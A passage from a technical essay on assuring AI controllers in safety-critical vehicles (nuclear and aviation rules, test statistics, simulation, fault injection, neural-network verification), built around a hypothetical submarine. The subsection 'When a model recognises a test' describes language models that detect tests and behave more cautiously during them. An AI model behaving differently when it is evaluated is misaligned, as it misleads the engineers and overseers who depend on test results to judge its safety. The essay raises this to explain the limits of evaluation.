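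The older rules may become more flexible too. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting applicants justify departures from the General Design Criteria in their licence applications, without a separate exemption. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency's chairman expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027. The proposal would keep the criteria, but more would depend on how well reviewers examine each argument for a departure.

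### AI in control and protection

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles for AI in September 2024 (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). Their paper covers the use of existing safety engineering principles, the architecture of AI systems and their management from design to deployment. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* reports that the paper also discusses managing AI according to the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. By that reasoning, a model that could trip a reactor would need far more scrutiny than one that suggested a maintenance date.

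The paper does not settle what evidence such a model would need. CNSC, ONR and NRC state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance. In the same month, NRC held a workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI, to prepare for future safety reviews (NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*).

Existing digital guidance suggests that a learned controller would be easier to justify in the control system than in the protection system. A model in the protection system would have to meet the standard for exhaustive testing, which would be difficult, and several models might share a flaw. The control system is backed up by a separate protection system, so an applicant who can show that the plant stays safe when the model fails doesn't have to prove that the model is always right.

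Even a learned model confined to the control system could cause a failure that criterion 25 does not cover. The criterion concerns a single malfunction, such as an accidental rod withdrawal, but a model that controlled both the rods and the coolant pumps could withdraw the rods and slow the pumps at the same time. Engineers would have to check that the protection system could handle this combination, as the 2024 guidance on shared platforms implies.

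### How aviation differs

| | Nuclear power | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Main defence against a faulty controller | A separate protection system and independent manual controls | Redundant and often dissimilar computers, with partitioning between programs |
| Treatment of shared software flaws | Assume the flaw disables the system, then check that the plant stays safe | Develop the software rigorously, and add dissimilar systems for the most critical functions |
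| Usual response to a dangerous fault | Trip the reactor and keep cooling it | Keep flying on the remaining systems |
| Numerical threshold | A shared failure counts as minor if it adds less than 1 in a million per year to the risk of core damage | Each catastrophic failure condition may occur once in a billion flight hours |

The two thresholds look closer when converted to the same unit. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and just meets the aviation limit would have a risk of 3 in a million per year from each catastrophic failure condition. But the thresholds measure different things, because the aviation limit applies to how often a failure condition occurs, while the nuclear calculation can start by assuming that the software has failed.

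The industries differ mainly because a reactor can stop, unlike an aircraft in flight. But a reactor's fuel still gives off heat after a trip and needs cooling, so nuclear plants also have functions that must keep running.

The submarine's propulsion falls between the two. Stopping an overheating motor protects the machinery, but it could kill the crew if the vessel needs thrust to avoid hitting the seabed. The NRC recognises that some components have more than one safe state, and asks reviewers to check that the rules for conflicting commands cover all of those states. A protection system for the submarine would therefore need reliable information about the vessel's depth and surroundings, from sensors that the main controller could not corrupt.

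## How much can testing show before deployment?

Tests can cover only a tiny sample of a sonar model's possible inputs, so they cannot be as exhaustive as the American nuclear rules on shared flaws require. According to the National Academies report, mathematical methods of checking do not scale to large neural networks, so developers have to rely on testing. What a sample of tests can show depends on its size, how closely it resembles real use, and what else engineers know about the system.

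### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is:

P(no failure in *n* hours) = e^(−λ*n*)

If the controller does run for *n* hours without failing, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−λ*n*) equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they can't rule out:

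λ = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

| Failure-free hours | Continuous running time for one vehicle | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4 months | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 34 years | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1 in 1 billion hours |

Even a thousand vehicles would need 340 years to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

The same rule applies to separate trials. The simulated drone passed a tree on all 20 flights in still air, but its true failure rate on such flights could be as high as 14%. The rule also gives the number of trials needed to find a fault. The Space Shuttle's timing error had an estimated 1 in 67 chance of occurring at each start, so engineers would have needed about 200 starts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

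One failure during the test raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If developers then repair the controller, the earlier test hours may no longer count, because the repair could introduce a worse fault. On the submarine with one model, retraining the shared layers to correct a sonar error would restart the count of those hours for the air supply too.

### The case against proof by testing

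Two pairs of researchers argued in 1993 that testing could not establish extreme reliability. One pair, Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Even if engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

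Even if developers fix bugs and project the improvement forward, reaching the target can still take impractically long, as Butler and Finelli showed with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as developers removed the first bugs. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

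Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In a command and control system they examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

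Software does not wear out, as Butler and Finelli accept, but its failures in service still have a probability because the situations that trigger its faults arise unpredictably. This answers some engineers' objection that software doesn't fail at random because a program either contains a fault or does not.

Others have argued that, because proof is impossible, it is acceptable to certify software without it. Littlewood and Strigini reject that conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argue that a safety assessment should reveal when engineers have limited grounds for confidence, so that people can decide whether to accept the risk. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

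### What prior evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if an engineer knows only that a system has run for *n* hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *n*/(*n* + *t*). The system therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving another *n* hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the engineer can be 95% confident of only about 53 more.

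To claim more, engineers need evidence from outside the test, such as a careful design review or the developer's record. Even a good record gives limited assurance. If all ten of a developer's previous products met their safety target, and nothing else is known, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target.

Conservative Bayesian methods combine such evidence with test results while assuming the worst about anything the engineer can't justify. In the version by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the engineer states only *p*, the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, it fails each time it has to act with some unknown probability *q*. After *N* uses without failure, the probability that it survives another *M* is:

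[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^(*N*+*M*)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)^*N*]

The engineer then uses the value of *q* that makes this probability lowest. This worst value is moderate, because a high failure probability would probably have shown up in the tests and a very low one would do little harm later. The table gives the results of this formula for a large number of tests.

| Prior probability of no dangerous faults | Chance of surviving as many uses again, at worst | Chance of surviving ten times as many, at worst |
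|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use such methods to argue that an engineer who is 95% confident the software has no faults can extrapolate from *n* failure-free hours to another 10*n*. But most of that assurance comes from the prior belief. Fault-free software never fails, so even before testing, the engineer could claim a 95% chance of no failures over any period. Testing raises this to 96% over those 10*n* hours.

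Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest accepting a system in stages. Given strong prior evidence, 10,000 hours of tests could support 100,000 hours of operation, perhaps the first year of a small fleet. If the fleet completes that year without failure, that record becomes evidence for the next year. They acknowledge the criticism that early users bear more risk, but consider the approach sound if the prior confidence is justified and the initial risk is tolerable.

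That condition is hard to meet for a learned controller. Bloomfield and Rushby base prior confidence on a thorough understanding of the design, which they consider infeasible for systems that learn from examples. A sonar classifier will almost certainly make some mistakes, so *p* is close to zero and the formula gives almost no guarantee. A simple, separately written program for atmosphere control could justify a much higher *p*, but that advantage is lost if one model runs both functions.

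These calculations also assume that one test result doesn't affect the chance of the next. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite work showing that even small departures from this assumption can matter significantly. For example, engineers learn less from a thousand hours in the same calm water than from a thousand hours in varied conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, when the other evidence is weak, more failure-free runs can even reduce an engineer's conservative confidence, because a long run of successes could come from software that falls just short of the requirement.

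### Ten thousand combinations of modes

Combining functions gives engineers more to test. Suppose each of the submarine's four functions has ten operating modes, such as silent running for propulsion or a fire response for atmosphere control. If the functions are truly separate, engineers can test 40 modes one at a time. If one model runs all four, any mode of one function could affect the others, so there are 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations of modes to test.

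To show that the failure rate in each mode is below 1 in 1,000 hours, engineers need 3,000 failure-free hours per mode. That comes to 120,000 hours for the separate functions and 30 million for the joint model. This comparison somewhat overstates the federated design's advantage, because its functions still exchange data and engineers would have to test those connections too. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler give a similar reason for limiting connections. They argue that accurate reliability analysis is practical only if each reliability model has to include few interacting components and their interactions are simple.

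Combinatorial testing reduces the number of joint modes to try by covering every small combination of modes instead of every complete one. The most common form, pairwise testing, covers every pair of modes from different functions. Any two of the submarine's functions have 10 × 10 = 100 possible pairs of modes, and each test covers only one of them, so engineers need at least 100 tests. If they choose the tests well, 100 are enough for all four functions, because each test covers one pair of modes for each of the six pairs of functions.

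| What the tests cover | Minimum number of tests | A failure they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every mode once | 10 | Silent running disrupts the fire response |
| Every pair | 100 | The disruption occurs only if the sonar is also sending pulses |
| Every group of three | 1,000 | It occurs only if a torpedo is also ready to launch |
| Every joint mode | 10,000 | It occurs only if the fire starts before silent running |

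A set of 100 pairwise tests includes only a tenth of the possible three-mode combinations, so it would probably miss a failure that requires one particular combination of three. Pairwise testing can also miss failures that depend on the order of events, their timing or the exact readings within a mode. The problem with exact readings is worse for a learned controller, because a single sonar mode includes an enormous range of sounds. The National Academies' report notes that developers have to assume a model behaves sensibly between the examples they have checked, though some models do not reliably do so.

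Covering modes and estimating a failure rate are different tasks. Pairwise tests are good for finding conflicts between functions, but they give rare and common situations equal weight, so engineers can't count them directly as *n* in the 3/*n* formula. To estimate the failure rate in service, they must test each situation in proportion to how often it will occur. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* shows how to adjust the bound when the actual proportions differ from those tested.

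The adjustment can be large. Suppose the submarine passes 10,000 hours of tests, of which only 100 are under ice. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 per hour for the tested mix of conditions, but 3 in 100 per hour under ice. The tests would therefore provide very little evidence that the submarine was safe on a long Arctic patrol.

### Simulation and test rigs

Simulation removes much of the time limit that concerned researchers in 1993. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulation of the vessel at 100 times normal speed, they could complete 3 billion simulated hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini recognised in 2011 that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test equipment is accurate and whether the method of judging results is correct.

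Even a small doubt about the simulator can outweigh a huge number of simulated hours. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the simulator is realistic enough, but if it isn't, the real controller could fail once in 10,000 hours. The remaining 1% of doubt adds a risk of one in a million per hour, a thousand times aviation's limit.

Butler and Finelli showed that slow functions are easier to test faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, but one that receives a single input per day would need only 1.3 years. Atmosphere control can make its decisions fairly slowly, but it would lose this advantage under a joint model that updates every command ten times a second.

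A hardware-in-the-loop rig connects the real controller to a simulated vehicle. The controller receives electrical signals like those from real sensors, and the simulator calculates how the vehicle responds to the controller's commands. The rig can reveal late commands, overloaded processors and faulty connections that a software simulation might leave out. Because the real hardware runs at its normal speed, ten rigs running for a year produce only about 88,000 hours of testing. If no failures occurred, those hours would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 29,000 hours.

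### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) explains that a simulator that is easier than reality hides failures and creates false confidence. One that is unrealistic in other ways wastes engineers' time by reporting failures that would never happen.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) measured how often simulation misses real failures in a robot steered by a neural network. The researchers searched for disturbances that made the robot leave its permitted area, then compared the results in simulation with those on the physical robot. Simulation identified 67% of the disturbances that caused real failures. Another 28 disturbances sent the physical robot out of bounds but not the simulated one. The researchers suggest that differences in friction, lighting, sensor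 noise or the robot's movement could explain the misses.

These figures come from one robot, and the researchers deliberately looked for harmful disturbances, so the share may differ for a submarine. But they are strong evidence against treating a simulation without failures as proof of safety. If a simulator misses a third of real failures, more runs won't reveal them unless those runs include conditions the simulator represents correctly.

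Self-driving car developers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator can be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing how it sees. Developers also often compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer, so the deployed model can differ from the one they first tested, and they have to test it again.

Engineers can filter out false alarms by repeating each test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses three, and treats a failure as a genuine defect only if it occurs in all of them. This saves effort, but it could discard a real failure that only the most realistic simulator reproduces. It also can't reveal a danger that all three leave out. Engineers should still investigate a severe failure that appears in only one simulator.

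### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and observe whether the defences work. They might freeze a depth reading to simulate a broken sensor, change a stored value as radiation can, delay a message or cut power to one computer.

Injecting faults deliberately can greatly reduce testing time. Suppose radiation flips a bit in the submarine's controller once in 10,000 hours. Engineers inject 1,000 flips, and the controller handles them all. By the 3/*n* rule, they can be 95% confident that it mishandles at most 0.3% of such flips. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 3 dangerous failures in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this by waiting for natural flips would take 10 million hours.

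The result of fault-injection testing depends on knowing how often faults occur and injecting realistic ones. The computers on Qantas flight 72 could handle a single false spike in the angle-of-attack data but not a badly timed pair, so engineers who injected only single spikes, even thousands of them, would have concluded that the defence worked.

Fault injection is especially useful for integrated systems because one fault can affect several functions. If engineers freeze the submarine's depth reading, they should check the fans and the weapons as well as the motors. The method is better suited to broken parts than to gaps in training, because engineers can reproduce a failed microphone fairly accurately but can't inject a misunderstanding that nobody has thought of.

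### Searching for rare failures

Most runs in a random simulation test situations that the controller handles easily. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the tests, then corrects for this when estimating how often they occur. Suppose a near collision occurs in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with other ships. A simulator that makes near collisions 1,000 times more common would produce about 100 of them in 10,000 runs, and engineers would count each as one thousandth of a near collision. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the simulator leaves out an important kind of encounter.

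Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances at each moment, such as a change in current or a turn by another ship. The simulator calculates what happens next and reports whether the system has failed. The algorithm earns a higher score for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances. A failure caused by two independent disturbances with a 1 in 100 chance each, or 1 in 10,000 together, would therefore score higher than a failure caused by a single disturbance with a 1 in a million chance.

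Lee and colleagues first used the method on a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. The method requires no knowledge of the controller's internal workings, so it suits neural networks. On the submarine, it could find a sequence in which a misleading echo, a strong current and a slow pump together cause a collision, even if none of the three is dangerous alone.

Finding such a sequence gives developers something specific to fix, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that stress testing and estimates of failure probability may not cover every scenario, so they can't guarantee performance. The results also depend on the simulator and the disturbances it allows. If engineers leave out pump failures, the search can't show what happens when a pump fails.

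### When a model recognises a test

All of these methods rely on the controller behaving in service as it did under the same conditions in a test. Some language models can tell when they are being tested, and some have said so during the test. If a controller built on such a model behaves more cautiously whenever it detects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

Suppose the model recognises 90% of its tests and never fails in those. After 10,000 failure-free hours, only 1,000 hours provide evidence about its behaviour in service, so the upper bound from the 3/*n* rule is 3 in 1,000 per hour rather than 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the hours provide no bound. Engineers usually don't know what share it recognises, so they can't correct the figure this way.

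A smaller learned controller can have a similar problem even if it cannot detect that it is being tested. The National Academies' report describes a model that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. A sonar model trained in simulation could depend on a pattern in the simulated echoes that is absent from real ones. It could pass every simulated test and then perform worse at sea.

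Engineers can make tests harder to distinguish from service by replaying recordings from real voyages. They can also run the model in shadow mode, in which it receives live sensor readings but its commands go only to a recorder, so the test doesn't endanger the crew. However, because the vessel follows the crew's commands, shadow mode can't show how the model would cope with the consequences of its own decisions.

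## What can be proved about a learned controller?

Testing checks a controller on a sample of inputs, whereas formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody thought to test. A model can't pass by detecting that it is being tested, because the proof concerns the calculation that turns inputs into outputs. But engineers have to state the range and the property mathematically, and the proof does not extend beyond them.

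A program called a verifier either proves the property, finds an input for which the property fails (a counterexample), or stops without an answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a safety rule requires that y never exceed 1.5.

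The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is above the limit, the verifier can't prove the rule.

Yet the network never breaks it. The two differences are opposites, so at most one of them is positive, and y always lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic raised a false alarm because it added two maximum values that can't occur together. Splitting the problem into cases removes the false alarm:

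- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

If the limit were 0.8, interval arithmetic would be just as inconclusive, but the output really could exceed the limit, because the inputs 1 and 0 give an output of 1. The verifier would have to split the problem or find that counterexample to tell the two cases apart.

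Splitting takes a lot of computation because each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Ten such ReLUs can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce a 91-digit number of cases. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) note in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. This means that no known method avoids such rapid growth in the worst case.

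Modern verifiers put off splitting by calculating tighter bounds. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both parts of the small network gives:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the rule without splitting the problem into cases. On larger networks, such bounds are often too loose. The verifier then splits the problem, calculates new bounds for each case and discards the cases it has proved.

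### From collision advice to image recognition

In an early success in 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of the neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to advise an aircraft when to turn. Each has five inputs describing the encounter, 300 ReLUs and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Katz's team used a program called Reluplex, which extended a standard method for solving linear constraints to handle ReLUs. Some proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

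The same networks still appear in an annual contest for verifiers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case-splitting on graphics processors. In the main part of the competition, it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182.

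The largest network in the competition recognises images and has 138 million parameters, but this figure can be misleading because some of the network's problems allow only one pixel to change. That leaves far fewer inputs to cover than if every pixel could vary. Other image networks are deliberately small. The competition's vision transformers, a type of network similar to large AI models, have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

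One of the competition's developers measured how often α,β-CROWN reached an answer on six image networks that he had trained to make proofs easier. For each of 60,000 problems, the verifier had 1,000 seconds to determine whether any small change to an image could make the network misclassify it. It left 5% of the problems undecided overall and 14% for the hardest network.

A verifier can reach an answer without proving that a network is safe. One of the six networks classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the network would still be right for only 66% of images if every pixel could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8, classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, and the proofs covered 35%. For a submarine's sonar, a developer might therefore have to choose between a more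 accurate model and one that is easier to verify.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main competition, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect or unsupported answer, while NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one. They also include problems with known answers, because a false proof is hard to detect when no other verifier can find a counterexample. A developer could reduce this risk by using two different verifiers, or one that produces proofs a simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal.

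Rounding creates another gap because many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, while a vehicle's computer rounds each result. Near a safety limit, the same network can satisfy a property in the proof and narrowly violate it on the computer, so engineers need to leave a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

### Following the vehicle through time

Each command changes the readings that determine the next one, so a proof about a single command doesn't establish that the vehicle is safe. Engineers have to analyse the controller and the vehicle together, as a closed loop.

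They describe the vehicle at one moment by its state, a list of numbers such as depth, speed and pitch. The reachable states are all those that the vehicle can enter from a stated set of starting states. If R₀ is the starting set, R₁ contains every state possible after one step, R₂ every state possible after two, and so on. The unsafe set U might contain every state in which the submarine touches the seabed. The vehicle is safe if the two sets never overlap:

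R_t ∩ U = ∅ for every step *t*

Verifiers usually can't calculate the reachable states exactly, so they calculate a larger set that is certain to contain them. If the larger set doesn't overlap U, the reachable states don't either. If it does overlap U, the controller may still be safe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the vehicle could never enter.

Suppose the submarine starts within 1 metre of its ordered depth, and at each step the controller corrects half of the remaining error. After four steps the error is at most 6.25 centimetres. But an analysis that treats the error and the correction as independent adds their ranges, [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5], to get [−1.5, 1.5]. Its bound on the error grows by half at every step and exceeds 5 metres after four. If the seabed is 5 metres below the ordered depth, the analysis produces a false alarm that the submarine could hit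 it.

An analysis that tracks the link between error and correction can prove much more. After one step, the error lies within [−0.5, 0.5], which is inside the starting range of [−1, 1]. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the submarine stays within 1 metre of its ordered depth as long as the model of its motion holds.

A safety certificate is a function that gives a similar guarantee by marking out a safe region. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that engineers can then check a condition at each state instead of following every possible path. They found that the choice of method depends largely on the number of state variables and on whether engineers have explicit equations for the vehicle's motion. Control barrier functions, one type of certificate, can also correct commands during operation.

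Each added variable multiplies the number of states to check. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) illustrates this with a simple method that checks the points of a grid. With ten points per variable, a vehicle with four state variables needs 10,000 points and one with twelve needs a trillion. Better methods avoid checking every point, but systems with many variables remain difficult for them too.

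### How large a closed loop can verifiers handle?

In 2025, a separate competition for closed-loop systems had five verifiers and 12 benchmarks, most of them small by the standards of modern AI. The cruise-control network, for example, has five layers of 20 units. It must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to brake, and the following car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. A proof for those conditions covers very little of what happens on a road.

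In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared their own verifier, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 problems from that competition. The required property was false in four of the problems. CLIPPER proved the property in six of the remaining eight, and CORA, the strongest of the other verifiers, proved it in five.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
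| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 seconds | No proof |
| Simple car (unicycle model) | 4 | 50 | 79 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Navigation, first controller | 4 | 30 | 865 seconds | 265 seconds |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | No proof | No proof |

None of the six verifiers proved the docking or quadrotor properties. Docking has only four state variables, so the number of variables can't be the only obstacle. The way the vehicle moves also matters. CLIPPER describes the reachable states as a box aligned with the axes, which fits badly when the set rotates. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA did better on the car and navigation problems.

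The developers reported these results themselves, and they converted each vehicle's continuous motion into separate steps, so the proofs do not rule out a collision between steps. Verification results can also depend on the assumed timing of the controller. In the 2025 competition, the verifier immrax modeled control as continuous, while the others modeled commands as changing at fixed intervals, and their results differed on two benchmarks.

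A model of the whole submarine would need variables for its motion, machinery, battery, gases and weapons. It would also need to represent sonar signals, which no short list of numbers can describe. The published results therefore support verifying a small network that holds the submarine's depth, but not verifying a single network that runs all four functions.

### Repairing a controller that fails

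When a proof fails, developers can retrain the controller, but this may change its behaviour in situations it already handled safely. They could instead block the last command before the unsafe state, but by then it may be too late. A car going too fast will hit the obstacle even if its controller brakes.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present a method called ReachECO that uses the failed proof to decide what to change. It applies to controllers that divide the possible states into cells and give one fixed command in each cell. The repair works as follows:

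1. The verifier calculates the reachable states, including those between control steps, until it finds a possible violation.
2. It searches for a different command that would keep the vehicle safe from that point.
3. If no command works, it goes back a step and looks for an earlier change.
4. It combines all the required changes, because two repairs may need different commands in the same cell, and then repeats the verification from the earliest step affected.

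The finished repair changes only the selected cells of the controller. If the method can't find a repair, it returns "unknown".

On a cruise-control task, the researchers repaired all five controllers they had trained and proved that, within the model, none would ever hit the car ahead. The repairs changed the command in roughly 8% to 13% of the cells, compared with 97% for a method that retrained the same type of controller. The average task score also improved, from 2,434 to 3,861.

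In another example, a simulated car completed 1,000 sampled runs safely, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO made a repair by changing 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original problem was a rare danger or a false alarm. Both are plausible, since 1,000 clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000. The repair was so small that it was probably worth making either way.

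They also repaired and verified three controllers for a two-dimensional docking task from the closed-loop competition. Akinwande and colleagues compared different controllers, so the results don't contradict each other. The results suggest that developers can make verification easier by choosing a suitable type of controller before training.

The method would be hard to extend to the submarine. All three tasks had few state variables, and searching many steps ahead was slow. On a smaller version of the cruise-control task, verification and repair took an average of 163 seconds when the method searched without recording which states inevitably led to a crash, and 3 seconds when the researchers supplied those states in advance. A simple braking calculation identifies these states for cruise control, but nobody has a comparable formula for all the situations in which a submarine can no longer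 avoid losing its crew.

### Proving functions separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning splits one large proof into smaller ones, one for each function. Engineers write down what each function may assume about the others and what it guarantees in return. They prove each function's guarantees under its assumptions, then check that the other functions guarantee everything it assumes.

Suppose the submarine is travelling at 5 metres per second towards an obstacle. The sonar program guarantees that its reported distance is correct to within 50 metres. The propulsion program assumes this, and guarantees that it will stop the submarine in time by reversing the motors when the reported distance falls to 400 metres.

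| Step in the proof for propulsion | Distance |
|---|---|
| Shortest real distance when the report reads 400 metres | 350 metres |
| Distance covered during a 10-second delay before the motors respond | 50 metres |
| Distance needed to stop at 0.05 metres per second squared | 250 metres |
| Distance left | 50 metres |

The proof for propulsion needs only the reported distance and its maximum error, not the sonar echoes. If developers replace the sonar program with one that meets the same guarantee, the proof remains valid.

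Separating the functions greatly reduces the work of proof, as it does for testing, even after engineers add checks on the data they exchange. If each of the submarine's four functions had five state variables, with ten grid points each, separate checks would cover 4 × 10⁵ = 400,000 points. A joint check of all 20 variables would cover 10²⁰ points.

The guarantees can depend on each other. The power supply might guarantee a steady voltage if the motors don't draw too much current, while the motor controller guarantees to limit the current if the voltage is steady. Both guarantees would still be true if the voltage and current went out of range together, so they don't rule that out. Engineers avoid this circular argument by reasoning one time step at a time. They check that both the voltage and the current are acceptable at the start, then prove that each part keeps its guarantee for the next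 step if the other has kept its own so far, which means neither can be the first to fail.

As Rushby pointed out for the engine and thrust reverser, the written assumptions must also cover how each part behaves after it has failed. If the sonar stops reporting, the propulsion program no longer has the distance reading that its proof relies on. The interface could require the propulsion program to reduce speed when no valid report arrives.

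A single network for all four functions has no such interface, so engineers have nowhere to state the 50-metre guarantee. They would have to prove a property of the whole path from the sonar echoes to the motors.

Engineers could try to prove that the functions don't interfere with each other. For example, if two sets of readings differ only in the carbon dioxide level, the motor command should be almost the same. This property compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's older specification language could not express. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version allows properties that involve several networks.

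The property can be written down, but it is not easy to prove because it would have to hold for every possible sonar signal. The property could also conflict with the reason for combining the functions. In a fire, for example, the gas readings should influence the motors if the vessel has to surface quickly. Developers would need to either specify exactly when such influence is acceptable or keep separate models that exchange a few defined quantities, which would sacrifice some of the coordination.

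### Properties that engineers can't write down

The proof for propulsion depends on the sonar being accurate to within 50 metres. To prove that accuracy, engineers would need a mathematical description of every sound that a real obstacle could produce in every kind of water, and no such description exists. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists both the limited range of properties that engineers can express for neural networks and the difficulty of verifying large networks as current challenges.

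The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* explains that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties, which concern what an input means. A limit on shaft speed can be written as a condition on one number, but no formula separates the echoes of warships from those of other vessels.

| Function | Property that engineers can state | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | Shaft speed stays below its limit | Whether the vessel needs to move at that moment |
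| Sonar | The label stays the same under small changes to the signal | Whether the label is correct |
| Weapons | No launch command without a launch order | Whether the target is the one the captain intended |
| Atmosphere control | Scrubbers run whenever measured carbon dioxide is too high | Whether the sensor reading is correct |

Most proofs about perception cover robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't alter the answer. A sonar model that labelled every contact hostile would be perfectly robust but often wrong. Engineers can prove that a model stays correct on inputs close to recordings with known labels, but this gives little assurance about a vessel unlike any in the recordings.

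The changes that engineers can describe may also be far smaller than those that matter. One benchmark in the 2026 competition involves a camera moving inside a room, and its examples include movements of a hundredth of a millimetre. *Science of Safe AI* similarly criticises research on image attacks for often considering only small changes to pixels, although real disturbances include rain and fog.

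Researchers can describe larger changes by adding a second network that generates images. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator network produces each image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining the networks leaves only four inputs to vary, instead of every pixel, which makes a proof much more practical. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a wet taxiway at night if the generator can't produce one.

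Even a property that engineers can state precisely may be the wrong one, as in the Airbus accident at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software worked as designed, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

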